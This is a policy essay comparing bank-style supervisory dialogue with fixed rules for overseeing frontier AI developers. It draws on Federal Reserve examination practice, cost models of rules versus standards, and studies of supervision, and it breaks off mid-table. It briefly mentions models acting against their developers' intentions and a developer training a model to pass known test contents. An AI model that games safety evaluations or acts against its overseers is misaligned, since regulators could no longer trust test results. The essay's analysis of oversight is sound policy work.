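# Supervisory Dialogue and Fixed Rules in the Oversight of Frontier AI Developers

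## How bank supervision works and how it differs from fixed rules

Governments can oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, using two long-established methods. A legislature or agency can set rules in advance and penalise breaches, or the state can give officials standing access to a company and let them demand changes based on what they find. US federal examiners have overseen banks since the 1860s, and proposals to put examiners over AI companies borrow heavily from that experience.

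### Basic terms

Supervision is oversight by officials who have standing access to a firm's non-public information and discretion to act on what they find. Examiners, the officials who supervise particular firms, do not need to suspect a breach before they look. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes supervisors who read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at every level, outside any formal investigation. Discretion is an official's authority to choose what to investigate, what to demand and whether to penalise. An examiner might offer informal advice about a worrying practice, require the firm to change it, or start enforcement proceedings. Most of this happens through supervisory dialogue, the repeated and mostly confidential exchange in which examiners question a firm and tell it what to change.

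A fixed rule is a binding requirement whose content is written down before the conduct it governs, such as a speed limit or a minimum ratio of a bank's capital to its assets. (Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer any.) A standard is also binding, but it uses general words such as "reasonable care", and a court or agency decides case by case what they require. Principle-based regulation relies mostly on general requirements. The lawmaker states the outcome it wants and leaves firms and their regulator to work out how to reach it. Such a regime usually needs a supervisor to judge beforehand whether a firm's chosen method is good enough, whereas a standard can operate without one, as when a court decides after an accident whether a driver took reasonable care.

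Real regimes mix all of these. US banking agencies enforce half a dozen volumes of regulations, but they also apply a standard that lets them order a bank to stop any "unsafe or unsound" practice. Sometimes a single statute combines the methods. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, Congress told the agencies to sort banks into categories by capital. As a bank falls into lower categories, its agency must take certain measures and can use its judgement about others.

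Banking needs both fixed rules and supervision partly because nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure, which the rules are meant to limit. An environmental agency can measure what comes out of a chimney, but Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* points out that no agency can check compliance with a rule that a bank must run no more than a 1% risk of failure. Rules therefore set requirements for things regulators can observe, such as capital and holdings of easily sold assets. Examiners look at what these measures miss, because outsiders cannot tell from a balance sheet how carefully a bank made its loans, and a bank can take on new risks quickly.

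### Supervision since 1863

State governments were supervising banks in the early 1800s. Federal supervision followed the National Banking Act of 1863, under which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) chartered national banks and each bank had to deposit government bonds equal to the banknotes it issued. By Tarullo's account, the early OCC's only serious sanction was to close a bank that broke the statute. Closing a bank over a modest breach would have cut off credit to its customers, so the OCC sometimes practised forbearance, a supervisor's decision to delay or withhold action against a known problem. The threat of closure also gave examiners some bargaining power over imprudent habits that no law prohibited. But if a bank ignored their advice, the OCC could respond only if the bank had also broken the statute and the Comptroller was prepared to close it.

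Congress did not add milder remedies until 1966, when it let the banking agencies issue cease-and-desist orders against unsafe practices and remove bank officials. In 1978 it added fines and told the agencies to examine banks on uniform principles, which led to the modern system of ratings. Binding capital rules arrived only in 1985. Before then, the agencies treated minimum ratios as guidelines, and a breach just drew an examiner's attention. The rules have since multiplied, and large banks now also face requirements on liquidity, stress tests and plans for their own orderly failure.

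In the 1960s, examiners' decisions about individual banks together determined how much banking risk the country accepted. Capital and liquidity rules now set that level, yet examiners have more powers than before, and Tarullo finds that neither Congress nor the agencies have explained how those powers relate to the rules. Tarullo suggests that examiners should catch activities by which a bank, deliberately or not, defeats the purpose of rules it obeys. The obvious example is Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 after appearing to comply with most of its requirements for years.

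### A year at a large bank

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the parent companies of the eight banks it considers most important to the financial system: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley, State Street and Wells Fargo. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) is the fullest public account of this work. The researchers worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and had access to its internal records up to 2014. Several steps have changed since, but the general process is the same.

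At the start of the year, the senior officer responsible for the bank draws up a plan that identifies the bank's main risks and sets out what the team will monitor and examine. The bank does not see this plan. A committee of officials from across the Federal Reserve System decides the priorities and reviews them twice a year.

Examiners then receive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly figures on the bank's businesses and risks throughout the year, and they can request any report the bank produces. They are most interested in papers written for the board, because these show what the bank's decision-makers knew. The volume of material is a difficulty, and examiners reading the regular reports look mainly for changes.

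Examiners also meet frequently with the bank's managers. The senior officer sees the chief executive and directors, financial analysts see the chief financial officer, and risk specialists see the internal auditors. Examiners often ask several people the same question, since inconsistent answers can point to a problem. According to Eisenbach and colleagues, a typical question is "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" It tests how the bank reasons, which fits the Federal Reserve's general approach, in which the bank is responsible for managing its risks and the examiner judges whether its processes for doing so are sound.

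Formal examinations go deeper. In a targeted examination, the team picks one subject at one bank, such as its controls on commercial property lending. The team writes to the bank to announce the examination and request documents, then lists the questions it means to answer. It may test individual transactions. At the end, it presents its findings at a meeting and sends a written report. A horizontal examination reviews one practice across several firms at once, so that examiners can compare them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, these examinations used to cover nearly all large banks below the top eight but became smaller and more selective in 2026, and examiners will no longer criticise a bank merely for falling short of best practice.

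In the 2014 records, examinations took up less than a third of staff time on the largest firms. About 13% went to examinations of single firms and 16% to horizontal work. Another 11% went to informal deep dives, which teams often preferred because they were quicker to start. The remaining 60% covered routine monitoring and other work. The distinction between examinations and monitoring now matters to the bank because, under the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle*, which describes its programme for the largest firms, findings and ratings generally come from examinations.

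When examiners find a problem, they usually issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), a written notice to the bank's board or one of its senior committees that describes the problem and sets a timeframe for correcting it. The bank typically writes a plan, the examiners review it, and later they check that the fix has lasted. A more urgent version, the matter requiring immediate attention, covers serious risks and problems that a bank has neglected after earlier criticism. The process is slow. Among MRAs that the New York Fed issued to its largest firms from January 2011, those closed by November 2014 had stayed open for an average of 1.4 years, and those still open had been open for an average of 1.7 years.

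The same records show about 75 private notices for each formal action, the category that the public usually learns about. Over those four years the New York Fed issued about 1,340 MRAs and 160 of the urgent kind to the largest firms in its district, and it took about 20 formal actions.

Examiners now issue fewer notices, under a narrower test. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026), the Federal Reserve told examiners in a November 2025 statement of operating principles to concentrate on significant threats to a firm's soundness and give less weight to faults of procedure or documentation. Lesser shortcomings now receive only a "supervisory observation". At the end of 2025 the eight largest banks had 121 open notices, about 15 each, by the Federal Reserve's count. In late 2014 the New York Fed's largest firms had about 710, or roughly 60 each. The comparison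 is loose because the older group included foreign banks and insurers, but the fall is steep. It came before the Federal Reserve began a review of every open notice in February 2026.

The year's work feeds into a rating from 1 (best) to 5 under a system called CAMELS, named after its components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The Federal Reserve uses a separate rating for parent companies with assets of $100 billion or more, which covers capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A poor rating can raise a bank's deposit insurance premiums, require it to seek approval for new directors or senior managers, and block mergers. Ratings also depend partly on how their terms are defined. The Federal Reserve's *Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System* changed the test for a "well managed" firm, and the share of large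 institutions that passed rose after the change took effect in January 2026.

Ratings and MRAs are confidential supervisory information, which the law keeps from the public. So are memoranda of understanding, the agreements examiners use when a bank has several deficiencies at once. The more severe measures are written agreements, cease-and-desist orders and fines, most of which the Federal Reserve publishes. A bank that breaks a formal order can face fines, limits on its growth or a requirement to sell parts of its business. Examiners don't have to use these measures in order of severity, and they have other leverage too. For example, Tarullo observes that a bank seeking approval for a merger may work harder to address old criticisms.

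### Continuity, dedication and presence

Discussions of this model tend to conflate three features that can each exist without the others: officials watch a firm continuously, the same officials stay assigned to it, and they work in its building.

Under continuous monitoring, the supervisor receives information all year instead of at an annual inspection. This does not require a team for each firm. Market regulators, for example, use software to screen share trading for signs of manipulation across thousands of firms at once. For smaller banks, the Federal Reserve still relies on periodic examinations.

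A dedicated team is a group of examiners assigned to one firm, whether or not they sit in its offices. In 2014 the New York Fed's teams for its largest firms had between 8 and 21 members, with an average of 12. An average of nine risk specialists worked alongside them, bringing the total to a little over twenty people per firm. Another figure in circulation, 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest banks, is close to this total, but the New York records cover a different set of firms. The Federal Reserve requires the head of a team to move on after five years at most, barring special circumstances, and Eisenbach and colleagues found that heads had stayed for an average of 2.3 years.

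Each of the largest firms still has its own team, which the Federal Reserve now staffs from several of its regional banks and from the Board in Washington. The 2014 numbers are probably too high for today, since Tarullo cites an October 2025 report that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%. *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026) reported in October that the Federal Reserve is also reorganising supervision into five regions and plans to raise the size threshold for tougher requirements on banks.

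How much time supervisors spend at a firm is a practical choice. An embedded examiner is a member of a dedicated team who works on the firm's premises. The OCC has tended to post staff permanently at the largest national banks, while UK supervisors mostly work from their own offices and visit. The New York Fed has moved towards the UK arrangement. Its teams for the largest firms spent roughly 90% of their hours on site in the decade before 2014, and about 55% in 2014. Remote access to banks' systems had made the move possible, and managers also hoped that distance would help examiners keep an independent view. In nuclear power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors in offices at the plants, where much of what they need to see is machinery and the people running it.

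### How a fixed-rule regime works

Argument over a fixed rule happens in public, and mostly before anyone has to comply. In the United States, an agency usually publishes a draft, invites comments, considers them and issues a final text with an effective date. Firms then arrange their business to fit. Inspectors compare a firm's conduct with the text, often using reports whose contents the rule also prescribes. If they find a breach, the agency can seek a penalty, and the firm can argue before a judge that the rule does not cover its conduct or that the agency had no power to make it.

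Bank supervision offers a recent example of the drafting stage. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, had used the phrase "unsafe or unsound practice" for decades without a binding definition. They proposed one in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2025), published on 30 October. Comments closed on 29 December, according to the FDIC. The agencies adopted the final rule on 27 August 2026, and it took effect on 2 November, just over a year after publication of the draft. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), a practice now qualifies if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and is likely, if it continues, to do material harm to the bank's finances or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. A practice that has already done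 such damage may also qualify.

This rule constrains examiners more than banks, because it limits when examiners may issue an MRA. The OCC (2026) presents it as giving material financial risks priority over faults in policies, process and documentation. The rule also shows that the line between a rule and a standard can be blurred, since applying "prudent", "likely" and "material" still takes judgement. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable tests through guidance (Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”*, 2026), which an agency can revise through a much simpler process.

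The two approaches differ most in how appeals work. A firm accused of breaking a rule can argue from the rule's text, while a bank that disagrees with an MRA has to dispute an examiner's judgement, usually in private and before the agency that employs the examiner. Testifying to the Senate for the FDIC in February, Hill (2026) described plans for an independent office to hear supervisory appeals and said the agency had begun taking applications for reviewing officials.

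### Frontier AI developers

Few companies train frontier models. The best known in the United States are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and China has several, including DeepSeek. Laws usually identify these companies by how much computing power they use in training or how much they spend.

The dangers that concern governments include models that help people build weapons or break into computer systems, and models that act against their developers' intentions. These dangers are hard to list in advance because many of a model's abilities emerge in training rather than by design, and the developer discovers them afterwards by testing. Wills adds that many of the most serious risks are still speculative and that the technology changes fast enough to make rigid rules obsolete. Outsiders also learn about these abilities late. Much of the important activity may be internal deployment, a developer's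 use of a model within the company, including before any public release. A rule that applies only on release would miss it.

Developers have responded with safety frameworks, documents in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A framework can cover only the dangers its writers have thought of. Public rules have the same limit, and their writers also face a measurement problem familiar from banking. They cannot directly measure the probability that a model will cause a disaster, so they use proxies such as computing power. Bank regulators also rely on proxies, but they have a long record of failures to check them against.

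The table compares the two models in their plain forms, as US practice illustrates them.

| | Supervision | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Examiners can ask for any document and question staff without suspecting a breach. | Firms report what the rule lists, and inspectors check conduct against the text. |
| Timing | Examiners watch all year and can object before harm occurs, even where no specific rule applies. | The requirement comes before the conduct, and the penalty comes after the breach. |
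| Publicity | Ratings and most findings are confidential. Most formal orders are public, and agencies have begun to publish their examiners' manuals. | The draft, the comments and the final text are public, and penalties usually are. |
| Flexibility | Examiners can change their demands from one firm or one month to the next, within limits their agency sets. | The agency has to amend the rule, which can take a year or more. |
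| Appeal | A firm mostly appeals within the agency, over a matter of judgement. | A firm can go to court over the penalty, the meaning of the text or the agency's power to make it. |

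## Theory: when to write rules and when to rely on judgement

Legal economists usually treat the choice between writing requirements in advance (rules) and judging conduct later (standards) as a question of cost. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of creating and applying each. To set a speed limit, officials study a road once. If the law only requires a reasonable speed, each driver has to judge the road, and a court has to judge it again after a crash.

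### The cost of deciding in advance

A rule costs more to create than a standard because its drafters must settle difficult questions beforehand, including some that may never come up. A standard costs more to use. Every firm has to work out what the general words mean for it, often with lawyers' help, and a court or agency repeats the exercise when it reviews what the firm did. Put as a formula, the comparison is that a rule costs less overall when

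n(s − r) > R − S

Here R and S are the costs of drafting the rule and the standard, r and s are the costs of each decision under them, and n is the number of decisions people make before the rule goes out of date. The left side is the total saving from using the rule, and the right side is the extra cost of drafting it.

Traffic rules are soon worth the effort of writing because drivers make millions of decisions under them. A rule for frontier AI would apply to few decisions, because the field has few firms and changes fast.

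Whether a detailed rule or a general duty costs less overall depends on how many decisions it governs, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a government wants six developers to test each major model for dangerous capabilities before release. A detailed testing rule costs $5 million to draft, and a general duty to test "adequately" costs $500,000. Each release decision then costs $50,000 in legal and expert time under the rule and $200,000 under the general duty. The rule costs $4.5 million more to draft but saves $150,000 per decision, so it breaks even after 30 decisions. If each developer makes four such decisions a year, the six together make 24, and the rule breaks even after about 15 months.

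| | Rule lasts one year (24 decisions) | Rule lasts two years (48 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of the rule | $5.0m + $1.2m = $6.2m | $5.0m + $2.4m = $7.4m |
| Total cost of the standard | $0.5m + $4.8m = $5.3m | $0.5m + $9.6m = $10.1m |
| Cheaper option | Standard, by $0.9m | Rule, by $2.7m |

The answer reverses at 15 months. With 600 developers instead of six, the rule would pay for itself in under five days.

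The formula leaves out the time a rule takes to go from draft to effect. The US banking agencies needed just over a year to do this for their definition of an unsafe practice. On that timetable, the testing rule would have to remain useful for about 27 months after the draft was published, because it would take a year to come into effect and then be in use for 15 months.

A standard can also become easier to follow over time. If an agency publishes its first decision on what counts as "adequate" testing and follows it in later cases, the next developer can read the decision instead of guessing, and the standard begins to work like a rule. If an examiner settles the same point in a confidential letter, the examiner learns from the case, but the other five developers still have to guess.

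### The cost of mistakes

So far the comparison assumes that both methods reach equally good decisions. If they don't, the expected harm from wrong decisions should be added to r and s. In the two-year case the rule saves $2.7 million over 48 decisions, or about $56,000 a decision. That saving disappears if the rule's mistakes cause $56,000 more harm per decision, on average, than the standard's. For a $10 billion accident, this would happen if the rule raised the probability of the accident by about six in a million per decision. With stakes like these, drafting costs and legal fees hardly matter, and the choice depends on which method leads to fewer serious mistakes.

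A familiar complaint about rules is that they forbid some harmless conduct and permit some harmful conduct. Kaplow cautions that this complaint often confuses when a law's content is decided with how detailed it is. A lawmaker can write a detailed rule with many exceptions, and a court can apply a standard crudely, so it is unfair to compare a simple rule with a subtle standard and blame the rule's mistakes on its having been written in advance. This defence of rules is weaker for AI, because drafters can write exceptions only for situations they foresee.

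Standards fail in other ways. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. A somewhat inaccurate rule that companies understand may therefore prevent more harm than a better standard whose meaning they have to guess. A standard also relies on the prospect of a later ruling, which is a weak deterrent if the damage could exceed what the company could pay. Wills similarly argues that ordinary liability law may be poorly suited to societal-scale risks, such as the use of models in weapons development.

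Supervision settles what the law requires while the conduct is under way. If an examiner reads a developer's testing plan in March and objects to it, the developer learns what counts as adequate testing before the June release and can still change the plan. This is a real advantage over waiting for a court to decide, but the developer still could not have known the standard when it drew up the plan.

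Supervision by six teams of twenty examiners, close to the number per firm at the New York Fed in 2014, would cost $36 million a year at an assumed $300,000 a person. That is $1.5 million for each of the 24 release decisions in the example, ten times the difference between the rule and the standard. Supervision can justify this expense only by preventing harm. If an accident would cost $10 billion, the examiners would cover their cost by cutting its yearly probability across all six companies by 0.36 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a change for AI, though it seems a modest one. The nearest evidence comes from statistical studies of banks.

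### What an examiner can see and what a regulator can prove

Examiners can act on information that a fixed rule cannot use. *Economics of bank supervision* (2016), an earlier presentation of the work in Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend's *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (2022), starts from the premise that a bank left alone takes too much risk, because its owners' losses are limited and other people bear part of the cost of a failure. Both regulation and supervision try to correct this. Regulation needs "hard" information, which is verifiable, meaning that the regulator can prove it to a third party such as a court. Supervision can also use "soft" information, which is only observable, meaning that the examiner can see it and form a view but might not be able to prove it.

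A bank's capital ratio is verifiable, while an examiner's impression that the head of risk has lost the chief executive's confidence is at best observable. At an AI company, a regulator could prove how much computing power went into training a model, or that staff skipped a prescribed test. An examiner who spent months talking to the safety team might notice that its members had stopped raising objections because managers ignored them, which could matter more than the skipped test but would be very hard to prove.

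An impression like this is useful to an examiner only if the company responds to it or the law lets the examiner act on it. If the company refuses to change, the supervisor may have to seek a formal order, and a court reviewing the order will ask for evidence. US bank examiners can act on judgement without a formal order, for example by lowering a bank's management rating, because Congress and the agencies attached consequences to ratings. An AI supervisor with no equivalent power could do little with much of what it learned from conversations.

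Relying on judgement also has a drawback for the firm, which cannot easily disprove an impression that the examiner cannot prove. The ability to act on weak evidence lets supervisors move quickly, but it also makes a mistaken or unfair examiner difficult to correct.

Fixed rules can turn some of what an examiner would otherwise have to sense into documents that a court can read. For example, a rule could require developers to log every internal deployment and to record each safety objection along with the manager's reply. But staff who know that a court may read their objections might phrase them differently or stop writing them, so record-keeping rules only partly replace asking people questions.

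### Rules built on surrogates

Even when a regulator can prove every fact a rule depends on, the rule may measure the wrong thing. Tarullo calls a bank's capital and liquidity "surrogate measures" for its risk of failure. Capital rules give each type of asset a risk weight based mainly on its past losses, and a bank must hold more capital against assets with higher weights. The weights are reasonable only while the assets still resemble the ones regulators studied.

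Lines of credit show how that resemblance can fail. A credit line is a bank's promise to lend up to a certain amount when the customer asks. Under the original capital rules of the Basel Committee, the international group of bank regulators, a line of up to one year counted as zero and a longer line counted at 50% of its amount. Banks had to hold capital of at least 8% of the risk-weighted total. A bank therefore needed $4 million of capital to promise an ordinary company $100 million for 366 days ($100 million × 50% × 8%), but none to promise the same sum for 364 days. Banks predictably wrote a large share of their lines for just under a year.

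Tarullo presumes that regulators chose the zero weight from experience with lines of many lengths, from very short to almost a year. A customer is more likely to draw on a longer line. If that likelihood rises in proportion to length, and the lengths of the old lines were spread evenly up to a year, then extending them all to almost a year roughly doubles the risk. The risk weight stays at zero, and the banks comply fully throughout. This is an example of the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that patterns in past data can break down when a policy relies on them, because people adapt to the policy.

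Two supervisors at the New York Fed saw this happening, though the public could not, and described it in a 2004 book chapter. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators imposed charges on all committed lines. Tarullo has since heard that some banks formally label lines "uncommitted" while privately assuring customers that they will honour them. Banks do not formally report such lines to regulators, so someone has to be inside the bank to find them.

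Other surrogates fail even when no one is trying to avoid the rules. Regulators set risk weights on the assumption that banks check their borrowers competently, so a careless bank can hold the required capital against loans much worse than the weights imply. Large banks may also calculate part of their requirement with their own statistical models, and a flawed model can make the requirement too low. Before the crisis, some mortgage securities had very low weights because they combined a top credit rating with an insurer's guarantee. When the housing market collapsed, mortgages defaulted and some insurers could not pay.

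Regulators do have a cruder rule, the leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to total assets, so banks cannot avoid it by changing the mix of their assets. But it requires as much capital against a short-term government bill as against an unsecured loan to a start-up, so most regulators use it only as a backup. Tarullo's case for supervision rests partly on this dilemma between rules that banks can avoid and rules that ignore risk. Sending examiners after particular abuses should cost less than tightening the rules for every bank in anticipation of them.

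AI rules have similar problems. If legal duties begin at a certain amount of training computation, a developer can stop slightly short of it, or improve the model afterwards in ways the threshold does not count. An examiner could notice either, but noticing is only part of the task. In the bank example, removing the banks' incentive took a change in the rules.

### The case for supervising AI developers

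In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the article behind the shorter summary, Wills would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective outweighs the dangers of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed. Wills concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions.

The argument for overseeing frontier AI developers through supervisory judgement rather than fixed rules has five main premises. The first three, that developers can game rules, that the technology is complex and that it changes quickly, are reasons to expect fixed rules to fail. The other two, that the stakes are high and that there are few firms, are reasons to think close supervision is worthwhile and practical.

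Gaming means meeting a requirement in a way that defeats its purpose. The more predictable a regulator's checks are, the more easily a company can prepare for them, so an examiner who may ask for anything is harder to prepare for. The history of bank capital supports this for finance. AI companies are less certain to behave the same way, but they have plenty of money at stake, and a developer that knew the exact contents of a required test could train its model to pass. Defenders of rules can answer that regulators could publish the duty to take the test but keep the questions secret, or add a general clause against avoidance. Secret questions would help, but a general clause is really a standard, and someone would still have to discover the avoidance before applying it.

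A company can game examiners too. They depend on documents that the company selects and summarises, its staff far outnumber them, and its managers can always discuss a sensitive matter in person rather than in writing. The premise is therefore a stronger argument for wide powers to demand information than for confidence in what examiners will find.

The argument from complexity is that officials need long acquaintance with a company to understand it. AI developers are large organisations working with a technology that their own researchers only partly understand, and the government knows less than they do. Wills notes that supervision is well established in other industries with this imbalance, including aviation and nuclear power, and argues that it would let the state build expertise before committing itself to rigid rules. An opponent could accept all of this and still object to discretion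 over penalties. Officials need some freedom to choose which documents to request, because nobody can list in advance everything worth reading, but they do not need as much freedom to decide what a company must change. They would still learn a great deal if a legislature gave them broad powers to request information but only limited powers to punish.

The premise also raises a doubt about whether supervision could succeed, which is one of Wills's own conditions. Nuclear and financial regulators use agreed measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core, but there is no agreed measure of an AI model's safety. Supporters of supervision see this as a reason for flexibility, and they are right that a detailed rule would be premature. But without a measure, an examiner may also misjudge, and the company and the examiner's superiors would have little to check the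 judgement against.

The argument from speed is stronger. Safety can deteriorate between scheduled inspections or during internal deployment, and officials are unlikely to notice unless they receive information throughout the year. In Kaplow's terms, rapid change also shortens the life of any detailed rule.

However, supervisors who watch a firm continuously can still be slow to correct problems. The average notice that the New York Fed closed between 2011 and 2014 had been open for 1.4 years, which is longer than the break-even life of the testing rule in the example. Rules also age at different rates. A prescribed method for testing a model may be obsolete in months, while a duty to report serious incidents or preserve records could last for decades. The speed of change is therefore a good reason to keep the testing method out of law, but a poor reason to leave out the reporting duty.

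High stakes make expensive oversight easier to justify, as the $36 million calculation illustrates, but they are not evidence that examiners make better decisions than rule-writers. An examiner who wrongly allows a dangerous release does enormous harm. When a danger is clear enough, a flat prohibition might be safer because no official can be talked into waiving it. The benefits in the calculation are also uncertain while the gravest risks remain speculative. The nuclear power example calls for some caution, because dramatic accidents attract political attention and the industry may have more intensive oversight than the costs and benefits justify.

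The most straightforward premise is that there are few firms to supervise. Perhaps three to six American companies work at the frontier of AI. By comparison, the Federal Reserve applies its fullest supervision to eight banking groups, and the United States has 54 nuclear power plants. Dedicated teams are therefore affordable, particularly if the companies pay for them through fees, as is common in finance. Detailed rules are also harder to justify economically when they would apply to few decisions. This could change if powerful models become cheap enough for many companies to train. The government would then have to reserve close supervision for some companies and write a rule for choosing them.

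### Certainty, equality and official power

Those who favour fixed rules have objections that would stand even if examiners were competent and well informed. One is that supervision offers less legal certainty. The Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that a clear statute would improve safety and remove obstacles to innovation, because predictable rules are easier for developers to follow. Wills concedes that under supervision it may not always be obvious how to comply.

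The gap in predictability between rules and supervision may be smaller in practice than it looks. A supervised company can ask its examiner before it acts, while a company facing a rule that has fallen behind the technology may have no one to ask. But an examiner's reassurance depends on the examiner's memory, tenure and authority, and a new team can take another view. A company planning to spend billions of dollars on a model might therefore prefer a published rule it dislikes to a favourable conversation with an examiner.

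Equal treatment is harder to secure with so few firms. Suppose one examiner asks a developer for two more months of testing while another team lets a competitor with similar results proceed. The first company could lose customers during the delay, and because the exchanges are confidential, it may never learn that its rival had easier terms. Horizontal examinations reduce the problem inside the agency, but they do not let outsiders check whether firms are treated equally. Identical rules can also be unfair if companies differ, since a testing protocol suited to a chatbot company might fit a developer of scientific models badly. But everyone can read the rules and argue about them.

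The objection about official power is the most serious. An official who can delay a valuable product can influence matters the legislature never put under their control, and the company may find it easier to agree than to complain. Wills lists several versions of this danger, including arbitrary or biased decisions, excessive zeal that impedes useful innovation, and a mandate that spreads from catastrophic risks to other concerns. Examiners can also fail in the opposite way by deferring to the companies they oversee, which is an aspect of regulatory capture. Wills judges that careful design and good staff can keep these problems manageable, but that prediction needs evidence from institutions that have tried this approach.

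Fixed rules limit what officials may punish, but they do much less to stop officials from ignoring breaches. An agency with a clear rulebook still decides which breaches to investigate and whether to settle.

### From principles to rules

Governments do not have to choose one method permanently. *From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett and colleagues, places requirements on a spectrum from broad principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, to specific rules, such as that developers must test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Specific rules offer certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles are more adaptable and suit a regulator that does not yet know what conduct to require, but they create more uncertainty and cost more to enforce.

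Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with high-level principles, having regulators closely oversee how developers apply them, and urgently building regulators' capacity. They expect the regime to become more rule-based over time, at a pace that may vary by requirement.

The advice rests on three stated assumptions: the risks are poorly understood and changing rapidly, many safety practices are still new, and developers are best placed to improve those practices. The last is the most open to challenge. Developers have the models, the data and most of the expertise, but they may not want to adopt a safety practice that delays a product. The recommendation about oversight is therefore essential. If a legislature enacted the principles without funding the regulators, each company would decide for itself what "safe and secure" meant.

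Kaplow's formula suggests when to move from judgement towards rules. Once the appropriate test for a danger has stopped changing, or many more developers need to run it, n rises and a written protocol becomes worthwhile. This may happen years earlier for one danger than for another.

US banking also began with judgement and added rules later. More than a century passed between the first federal examiners and binding capital rules, and the examiners stayed on afterwards. This precedent supports starting with judgement, but it gives little reason to expect that rules will follow quickly or that judgement will become less necessary.

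### The missing baseline

The comparison with banking is weakest on how much risk to accept. The law could make banks almost perfectly safe by confining them to government bonds, but they would then stop lending to households and businesses. Policymakers therefore tolerate some chance of failure so that banks can lend. Capital and liquidity rules now set how much risk is acceptable, so an examiner who discovers the 364-day credit lines can object that the bank is taking more risk than the rules were meant to allow, even if the bank has not broken them.

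This also limits the examiner. Tarullo holds that where a regulation covers part of a bank's business, supervisors should not quietly raise the requirement, and they should not steer banks away from lawful activities that have no direct bearing on safety. Where no regulation applies, as with the liquidity of banks too small for the quantitative rules, supervisors have to make the basic trade-off themselves, preferably with guidance from senior officials.

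Most of an AI supervisor's work would involve judgements that neither the facts nor the law can settle. Two examiners might agree on every fact about a model, including a one-in-a-thousand chance that it will help someone carry out a serious attack, and still disagree about whether the company should release it, because one gives more weight to the medical research it would speed up. Neither has made a technical error, and the law gives no figure that would settle the question. Wills says that supervision would bring the public interest into decisions that companies now make alone, but this leaves open who decides what the public interest requires when safety and benefit conflict.

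Bank supervisors managed without a baseline in the 1960s, before binding capital rules, but they could learn from failures more often and with less harm than AI supervisors could. Most banks that fail are small, the economy can absorb some of those failures, and each one helps supervisors see where they were too lenient. A supervisor of six AI developers would see few comparable failures, and a catastrophic one would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn.

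Supervisors could also hold each developer to its own safety framework. That would give examiners a text to work from and would catch a company that abandoned its promises under commercial pressure. But it would also let the company choose the level of risk that everyone else has to bear, and a developer with a weak framework would face weaker demands than a cautious competitor. Comparing companies with one another would reveal the laggards, but not whether the best of them was safe enough.

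A legislature could supply part of the baseline. It might name the harms that matter most, state which ones no expected benefit can excuse, and say who decides the remaining cases. It could also set a maximum probability of disaster, but no one could observe whether a developer had exceeded it, which is the difficulty Tarullo describes in banking. Examiners would still have to judge what counted as enough evidence of safety, but they would be applying a public decision about which risks to prevent, and a company or a court could ask whether they had kept to it.

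## Statistical studies of whether bank supervision reduces risk

Banking is a good industry for testing how much harm examiners prevent, because the United States has had thousands of banks under similar rules but with different amounts of supervision. Most American studies find that supervision makes ordinary banks safer. They provide much less evidence about disasters, and none compares supervision with a better rule.

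### Weak banks attract examiners

Examiners spend more time on banks where they see trouble, and this selection makes supervision look harmful in a simple comparison. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) used confidential records of how Federal Reserve examiners spent their hours from 2006 to 2014. Banks that received more hours had more bad loans, more volatile earnings and lower profits. The paper reports that banks with ratings of 3 to 5 received two to three times the hours of highly rated banks, and its regression coefficients imply an even larger gap.

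The economy can bias the comparison the other way. Manela (2018), discussing another of these studies at a conference, noted that bad economic conditions might both make banks riskier and reduce supervision. The reduced supervision would then seem to have caused risk that came from the economy. Because one bias hides the benefits of supervision and the other exaggerates them, researchers cannot simply adjust the raw figures in one direction. Instead, they look for cases where the amount of supervision changed for reasons unrelated to a bank's condition.

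### An office moves to Dallas

One case involves savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. In 1983 the federal board in charge ordered the bank covering Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas to move from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. The relocation terms were poor, and 37 of the 48 staff in the supervision division resigned. Most of those who stayed were clerks or junior assistants, which left two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts.

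*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) treats the move as a natural experiment. It compares the district's roughly 170 federally chartered thrifts with those elsewhere, before and after the move. All of them had to follow the same federal rules on capital and investments. The figures below come from the 2018 draft, which covers the end of 1981 to mid-1985.

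| Measure | Change in the district relative to thrifts elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Riskier property investments as a share of assets | Up 3.5 to 5 percentage points on average, and over 7 points by the end of 1985 |
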